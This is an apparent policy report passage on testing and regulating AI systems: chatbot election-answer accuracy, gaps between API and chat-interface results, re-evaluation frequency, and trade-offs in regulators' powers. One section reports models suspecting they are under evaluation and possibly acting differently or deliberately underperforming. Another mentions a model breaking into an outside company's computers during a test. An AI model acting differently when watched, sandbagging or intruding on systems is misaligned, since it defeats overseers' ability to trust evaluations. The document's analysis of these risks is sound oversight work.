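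In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was inaccurate or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The products also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish but only 14% of the same questions in English, a difference that testing only in English would have missed.

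This testing required no legal powers, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question. A smaller sample would probably also have found faulty answers. If 13.9% of answers are faulty, an evaluator who asks 20 independent questions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The larger sample was useful for comparing products, languages and types of question.

Other outside tests have produced different figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. In Gardner's figures, 5.1% of all answers had a clear factual error. The two tests differed in their products, dates, questions and definitions of an error, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots improved between May and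 October. A law that only required companies to report "the error rate on election questions" would let them choose a test that produces a lower rate.

Publicity alone had some effect. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic questioned whether the test was fair to Claude, saying some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface instead of the chatbot that voters use. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web version.

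### Why the interface matters

Companies add features such as hidden instructions, filters and search tools to a model before releasing it as a chatbot. Researchers usually test the model through the developer interface (API) because they can send thousands of questions automatically. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether testing the chatbot itself gives the same results. Between March and May 2026, they sent questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both interfaces, repeating each question five times.

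On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface than in the chat product, and their answers were more consistent. Some differences were much larger. One version of GPT-5.4 scored 19 points lower in the chat product on a test of everyday reasoning. On a test of social bias, the same model did better than the older GPT-5.3 through the developer interface (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse in the chat product (90.8% against 93.9%). An authority that compared the two models on this test only through the developer interface would have picked the one that did worse in ChatGPT.

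Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate the chat products by adding publicly circulated copies of their hidden instructions. This made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat products, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. They couldn't confirm that a company uses exactly the same model behind both routes, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

These results are only loosely relevant to Anthropic's objection. They suggest that the developer interface more often makes a chatbot look better than worse, which would count against the company's explanation. But Wang and colleagues kept web search out of their tests as far as they could, and a chatbot needs current information to answer questions about voting. The company and the nonprofit could easily settle the dispute by asking the same questions on the same day through both routes and publishing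 every answer.

The difference between the two routes also changes from one model to the next, so an evaluator can't work out a correction once and reuse it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked two GPT models 50 health questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. With GPT-5.3, the chat product asked the user for more information in 76% of its answers, and the developer interface in 54%. With GPT-5.4 the pattern reversed, with the chat product asking in 52% and the developer interface in about 77%. The medical content differed less than the style, but a follow-up question can matter a great deal to someone who has left out an important symptom.

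Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers an automated connection that reproduces what consumers get. This would be a useful addition to an assessment mandate, because outsiders can't build one themselves. The statute should also say which version evaluators must test. To find faulty outputs, evaluators need the product in its normal configuration, including any saved history or medical records it uses. They also need the model without its safeguards to test for dangerous abilities.

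### Models that suspect a test

A test with the same product, questions and language as real use can still fail to reproduce it if the model can distinguish the two. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model the institute tested before release often considered that it might be under evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but the evaluator can no longer assume that it would behave the same way in real use. A clean result shows how the model acts when it suspects a test, which is weaker evidence of how it acts when it doesn't. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. Going from 3,000 clean tests to 30,000 would lower the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate tenfold, but the bound would still apply only to behaviour under test conditions.

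A bad result is still useful when a model suspects it is being tested. If the model attacks an outside computer anyway, for example, the evaluator has learned something important. But the suspicion makes a clean result a weaker reason for a developer to release the model. This problem is greater for tests of how a model tends to behave than for many tests of its knowledge, although a model could deliberately do badly on those too.

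Simple systems don't have this problem. The ranking tool doesn't distinguish test CVs from real ones, so an evaluator can trust a clean result as far as the sample allows. Evaluators of frontier models can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work, which are harder to recognise as tests, and by checking what the model does after release.

### How often to repeat an evaluation

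Companies keep changing their products after an evaluation, often without announcing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that silent updates can change the model evaluators are testing even when its name stays the same. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around 2 February 2026, partway through the study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries in reply to some election questions and began returning lists of links. The earlier results for those questions no longer described what voters saw.

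Laws and proposals differ widely on how often systems must be reassessed. The EU requires a conformity assessment before sale and after a substantial modification, New York City and Illinois chose yearly audits, and the Massachusetts proposal would require an evaluation at least every 120 days. Some developers also set their own schedules. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own policy, which it can change.

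A simple calculation shows what the interval does. Suppose a lasting fault appears at a random time, evaluators test every T days, and each test has sensitivity s. On average, the next test takes place T/2 days after the fault appears. If each test has an independent chance s of finding the fault, evaluators need 1/s tests on average, which means 1/s − 1 further intervals after that first test. The average time until discovery is therefore

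T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2).

With yearly tests and a sensitivity of 0.8, this comes to 365 × (1.25 − 0.5), or about 274 days. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured the sensitivity of these evaluations.

| Duty to test | Sensitivity | Average time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before release | 0.8 | Never, if the fault appears later |
| Every year | 0.8 | 274 days |
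| Every 120 days | 0.8 | 90 days |
| Every 120 days, with weaker tests | 0.4 | 240 days |
| After each change only | 0.8 | At once for 80% of the faults that changes cause; never for the rest |
| After each change and every year | 0.8 | 55 days for faults that changes cause |

More frequent tests are better if their quality stays the same. But three evaluations a year cost about three times as much as one, and evaluators are scarce. If the same team has to rush, its tests may become less sensitive, and at a sensitivity of 0.4 most of the advantage of testing more often disappears. Below about 0.36, tests every 120 days would take longer to find a fault than careful yearly ones.

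Splitting a fixed number of test questions across several runs also weakens each result. If an evaluator asks 3,000 questions in one run and finds no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Three such runs of 1,000 questions would each give a bound of only 3 in 1,000. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a test wrongly flags an acceptable system 5% of the time, running it three times a year will produce at least one false alarm in about 14% of years.

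The calculation is too optimistic where tests all miss the same faults. Suppose evaluators use the same questions every time, and these can reveal only 80% of faults. Tests every 120 days would find those faults after an average of 60 days but would never find the other 20%. Evaluators should therefore keep some questions the same, so that they can compare results over time, and replace the others. Changing the evaluator would also help to find faults that earlier tests missed.

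Temporary faults are another exception. If one update introduces a fault and another removes it 30 days later, a yearly test with a sensitivity of 0.8 has less than a 7% chance of catching it. Testing every 120 days raises the chance to 20%. Frequent tests are therefore especially useful for chatbots and other products that change from week to week.

Testing a system after each change would find many faults sooner than testing on any fixed timetable, because new faults are most likely to appear just after a change. But someone has to report the change. The developer first decides whether an update is important enough to count, and may honestly misjudge it. Outsiders could check cheaply by asking the system the same few hundred questions every week and looking for sudden shifts in the answers. Wang and colleagues have released a free tool that can monitor chatbots this way, though they note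 that a platform's terms of service may restrict automated questions.

A system can also become faulty without changing. If a state moves its registration deadline, a chatbot that gave the right date in September may give the wrong one in October. The ranking tool might work fairly for warehouse jobs but badly when the supermarket chain starts using it a year later to fill management jobs. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after a material update and also when the conditions of use change. In the second example, however, the vendor may not know about the new use, so the duty to report it would have to fall on the chain.

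## Would broader powers detect more?

Whether broader powers would uncover more dangerous or faulty AI systems depends on which powers a legislature broadens. It can extend the law to more systems, let the authority demand more from each company, or let the authority do more with the results. A duty to report every new use of an AI system, for example, would give the authority more to examine without adding staff.

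A mandate can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in the others. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models it receives in depth, but can do little more than publish what it finds. South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop breaking the rules, but mostly sees the company's own account of the risks. Coverage and access determine what an authority can find. An authority uses a power to ban a system only after it has found a problem, though having that power may affect how openly companies answer its earlier questions.

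### Why authorities might need wider coverage and access

A law with fixed limits can miss dangers that appear outside them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define "frontier model", because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can. They concede that legislators had probably added the cost limit to assure start-ups that the bill would not affect them, and that a regulator could take that assurance away.

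The case for covering models before release is stronger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that developers use their most capable systems to speed up AI research, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. The paper calls this use "upstream" of release because it shapes which products exist later and how soon. If a law exempts research but not deployment, a developer can label a model as research even when it writes most of the company's code.

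Broad powers also leave less room for evasion. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that companies can satisfy narrow tests while their models keep harmful abilities. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite Nvidia, which responded to US export controls by designing slower chips that fell just below the limit. A developer could similarly adjust a model to score too low on a benchmark to trigger registration. An authority that can change its tests without notice is harder to fool. However, designing around a limit can also serve the law's purpose, as when a company removes a dangerous ability to avoid an evaluation.

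Some advocates want deeper access to developers rather than rules that cover more of them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Extending SB 53 to hundreds of smaller developers would not solve that problem.

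### Wide coverage or deep evaluation?

An authority with a fixed budget has to choose between examining many systems briefly and a few thoroughly. Suppose a law covers 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 are dangerous, and the authority doesn't know which ones.

It could review the documents for all 1,000. If this review has a sensitivity of 0.3, it finds 20 × 0.3 = 6 of the dangerous systems. With a false alarm rate of 0.1, it also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 acceptable ones, so only about one flagged system in 17 is dangerous. Screening tools can be this poor in practice. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed many cases and raised many false alarms.

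Alternatively, the authority could run deep evaluations of the 100 systems it finds most suspect. Suppose 12 of these are dangerous, and a deep evaluation has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. The authority then finds about 10 dangerous systems and wrongly flags about 4 of the 88 acceptable ones. It misses all 8 dangerous systems outside the group because it never examines them.

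The authority could also combine the two methods by reviewing all the documents first, then running a deep evaluation of every system flagged in the review. Only 6 dangerous systems reach the second stage, which finds about 5 of them.

The table includes staff time, based on an assumed two working days per paper review and 20 per deep evaluation. It leaves out the time spent choosing the suspect systems.

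| Design | Dangerous systems found | Acceptable systems wrongly flagged | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review of all 1,000 | 6 | 98 | 2,000 |
| Deep evaluation of the 100 most suspect | 9.6 | 4.4 | 2,000 |
| Paper review of all, then deep evaluation of the 104 flagged | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4,080 |
| Deep evaluation of 100 chosen at random | 1.6 | 4.9 | 2,000 |

The two-stage design costs about twice as much as the targeted one and finds half as many dangerous systems. If the paper review has sensitivity s, the two-stage design finds 20 × s × 0.8 dangerous systems, while the targeted design finds 9.6. The two designs find the same number when s = 0.6, so the paper review would have to catch twice as many dangerous systems as it does. This assumes that the deep evaluation catches 80% of the dangerous systems that reach it. It might catch more if the dangers that show up in documents are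 also the easiest to find by testing, but at a sensitivity of 0.3 it could never find more than the 6 dangerous systems that the paper review sends to deep evaluation.

The targeted design depends just as heavily on which systems are chosen as suspects. If the 100 systems included only 6 dangerous ones instead of 12, deep evaluation would find about 5, no more than the two-stage design. A random choice would include only 2. Wide coverage also has some value, because a paper review of the 900 systems outside the suspect group could be expected to find two or three of the 8 dangerous ones there, though it would also produce about 89 false alarms.

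#### Evidence from factory inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether more inspections reduce pollution. The economists, who also ran the audit experiment in Gujarat, worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories. Those factories complied only slightly more than the others, although an earlier version of the study found that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect them and to cite them for violations.

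Inspections worked better when the regulator chose which factories to visit. It visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimated that these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator achieved this even though it knew little about how much each factory polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

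This is good evidence for letting an authority choose its targets, though AI systems may be harder to choose between, because a new model has no record like the one a regulator builds up over years of visits to a factory. The authority could instead consider the developer's earlier incidents, how many people use the system, and what it can do without human approval.

### Mandates that exceed an authority's capacity

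Guha and colleagues describe two ways AI regulation can go wrong even when its aims are sound. Regulatory mismatch means a rule doesn't reduce the harm it targets, often because nobody has the technology or staff to carry it out. A value conflict means two aims obstruct each other. For example, an agency needs data on race or disability to test for bias, but privacy rules restrict collecting it. When the US government told its agencies to assess their programmes for racial equity, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work.

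If a registration rule covers too many systems, officials are less likely to notice errors in any of the filings and may overlook the ones about the most serious risks. Guha and colleagues noted in 2024 that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models, so a rule that covered even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a register.

Broad duties can also go unenforced for years. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a public database, with penalties of thousands of dollars a day for delay. Guha and colleagues cite a sample in which almost 55% of trials had violated the reporting rules, while officials avoided punishing anyone. But they also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Registration may improve behaviour even when the authority does little checking, at least among firms that expect to be caught.

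Estimates of how many people an AI regulator needs vary widely. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) scaled the staffing of other safety regulators to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion. The medical-device comparison gives 100 to 200 people, aviation 600 to 900, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 1,250 to 2,000. The industry has since grown many times over. Even the lowest figure is well above the roughly 40 safety specialists in the EU's AI Office.

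Authorities also have trouble filling the posts they can afford. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. They therefore advise against creating a single new AI agency, which would compete for the same few people and would have to take over or coordinate the work of at least eight existing agencies. They recommend incident reporting, which needs relatively little expertise to run, and private audits under public supervision.

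Automation could change the balance between coverage and depth. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that automated evaluations could lower regulators' costs if they were good enough. In the example above, cutting a deep evaluation from 20 days to 5 would let the authority run 400 of them for the same money. But the paper notes that many current evaluations measure what a model can do without establishing how dangerous that ability is. Automating such tests would produce more results without making them more informative.

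### The risks of broad powers to act

False alarms do much more harm when they lead to bans, so an authority that may only ask further questions can tolerate far more of them. If the authority in the example banned every system that its paper review flagged, it would remove 98 acceptable systems from the market to stop 6 dangerous ones. Even if it relied on a deep evaluation instead, it would wrongly ban about four.

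Companies may also write less down if every document could become evidence against them. New York City employers had a similar reason to keep unfavourable bias audits private. A law could reduce this problem by offering lower penalties to companies that report faults promptly, as the US aviation regulator does for pilots who report unintentional violations to a confidential system. Companies that deliberately conceal faults should not qualify.

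Broad powers are also more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially when they rest on an old statute. Winter and Bullock calculate that President Biden's reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The AI companies that commented on the rule did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. Clear wording in a new act would resolve that objection, but it would not help an authority prove a danger that it can express only as a probability. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* notes that courts and agencies often lack mature standards for such evidence.

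Officials can also misuse the powers for political ends. Winter and Bullock write that the US government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its lawful position in a contract negotiation with the Pentagon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an example of worrying state control. They fear that licences for frontier models would lead to limits on models that anyone can download, and eventually on what researchers may publish.

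Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Voluntary testing before release scores low on this scale, and a release ban by emergency decree scores high.

The second criterion fits some AI dangers better than others. A developer is much more directly responsible when its model breaks into another company's computers during a test, as happened to Hugging Face, than when its model helps someone else commit a crime. In the break-in case, the developer's government would also be responding to harm that had already occurred.

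A different objection, which Steven Koonin makes in a paper for the Hoover Institution, is that no country can control AI development on its own, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. He considers it much more feasible to regulate how people use AI. He may be right about preventing dangerous capabilities from existing anywhere, but detecting them requires less control. The AI Office can test a model offered in Europe even if it can't stop anyone from training a similar one elsewhere.

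Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the work by Guha and colleagues, warns that setting up the necessary agency and standards would take months if not years, and that smaller firms would find the requirements hardest to meet. Exempting small developers would reduce this burden but leave some dangerous models unexamined.

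### Broad information powers, with conditions on the rest

Many of these objections concern what an authority may do with a result, so one compromise is to give it wide powers to collect information but place stricter conditions on intrusive tests and bans. Winter and Bullock support a version of this in which governments introduce reporting duties, whistleblower protections, audits and more public evaluations now, while hiring the experts they might need later. They leave out wider emergency powers because of the risk of abuse. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues defend California's law on similar grounds, since acting too early can entrench bad rules, waiting can leave the public exposed, and better information makes both mistakes less likely.

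Suppose that, in the earlier example, incident reports and whistleblowers lead the authority to four of the eight dangerous systems outside its suspect group, and these replace four acceptable systems on the list. Then 100 deep evaluations with the same tests would find about 13 dangerous systems instead of 10.

The conditions for testing could cancel this gain. Suppose the authority may test a system only if the company's documents are inadequate, and 3 of the original 12 dangerous suspects have thorough but misleading documents. The authority can then test only 9 of the 12 and detects about 7. If 6 have such documents, it detects about 5, which is no better than the two-stage design.

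The law should therefore let several things trigger a test, such as an incident, a credible whistleblower report, a sudden change in capability or random selection. The AI Office partly meets this standard because it has the power to investigate systemic risk without first finding the provider's documents insufficient. Christoph warns that the EU's system could still produce paperwork that satisfies the law without yielding useful safety information. To avoid this, officials would have to use the documents to decide what to test next.

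The freedom to choose targets made the Indian inspections more effective, but it also lets officials single out a company that has criticised the government. Published criteria and written reasons would make this harder, and a fixed share of random evaluations would also show companies that any of them could be selected. Random evaluations would seldom find a danger, though. If the authority ran 20 a year among the 900 unsuspected systems, it would have about a 13% chance of finding any of the eight dangerous ones.

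Bans need to be based on evidence, because an authority that acted on suspicion alone would make too many mistakes. Requiring a deep evaluation that finds a serious danger, reasons that a court can review, and a right of reply would reduce wrongful bans. But leaving out emergency powers, as Winter and Bullock do, creates a serious gap. If evaluators found that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen, the authority would have to wait for the legislature. A short order that expires unless a court approves it would close most of that gap, and would be much harder to turn into permanent control over a company than an open-ended order.

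These powers do not all have to be in one statute. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) predicts that effective regulation will depend less on one exhaustive law than on several compatible instruments, including documentation, evaluation standards and incident reports. Legislators could then adopt information duties first, if the separate laws use the same definitions and let authorities share what they learn.

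### Preparing for the dangers that reviews miss

Even the targeted design in the example misses about half of the dangerous systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society should rely on many defences rather than mainly on controlling models. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what a review of any one model can achieve.

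In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A release ban might therefore delay public access to similar capabilities by a few months. Governments could put the same effort into helping hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and into improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether an attacker uses an approved model, an unapproved one or no AI at all. Software companies already protect themselves this way, using automated tools that have long found vulnerabilities faster than any person could.

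Resilience helps less against some faulty outputs. A hospital can repair its software before an attack, but an applicant unfairly rejected by a ranking tool may never learn that there was anything to challenge, so someone has to test the tool.

The argument also depends on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop and soon exceed any limit that Kapoor and Narayanan now assume. If that happens, a power company that needs five years to replace old equipment could not keep up. The prediction has some support from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, including open-ended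 AI research.

The shortage of government capacity affects resilience too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. An authority that struggles to evaluate five developers might find it even harder to protect thousands of hospitals.

Evaluations and resilience can support each other, because defenders need to know which attacks to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that good testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. If evaluators find that an unreleased model can break into a common type of hospital software, even a month's warning would let many hospitals install a fix. The evaluators would need access to the model and permission to share the warning, but not the power to block its release.
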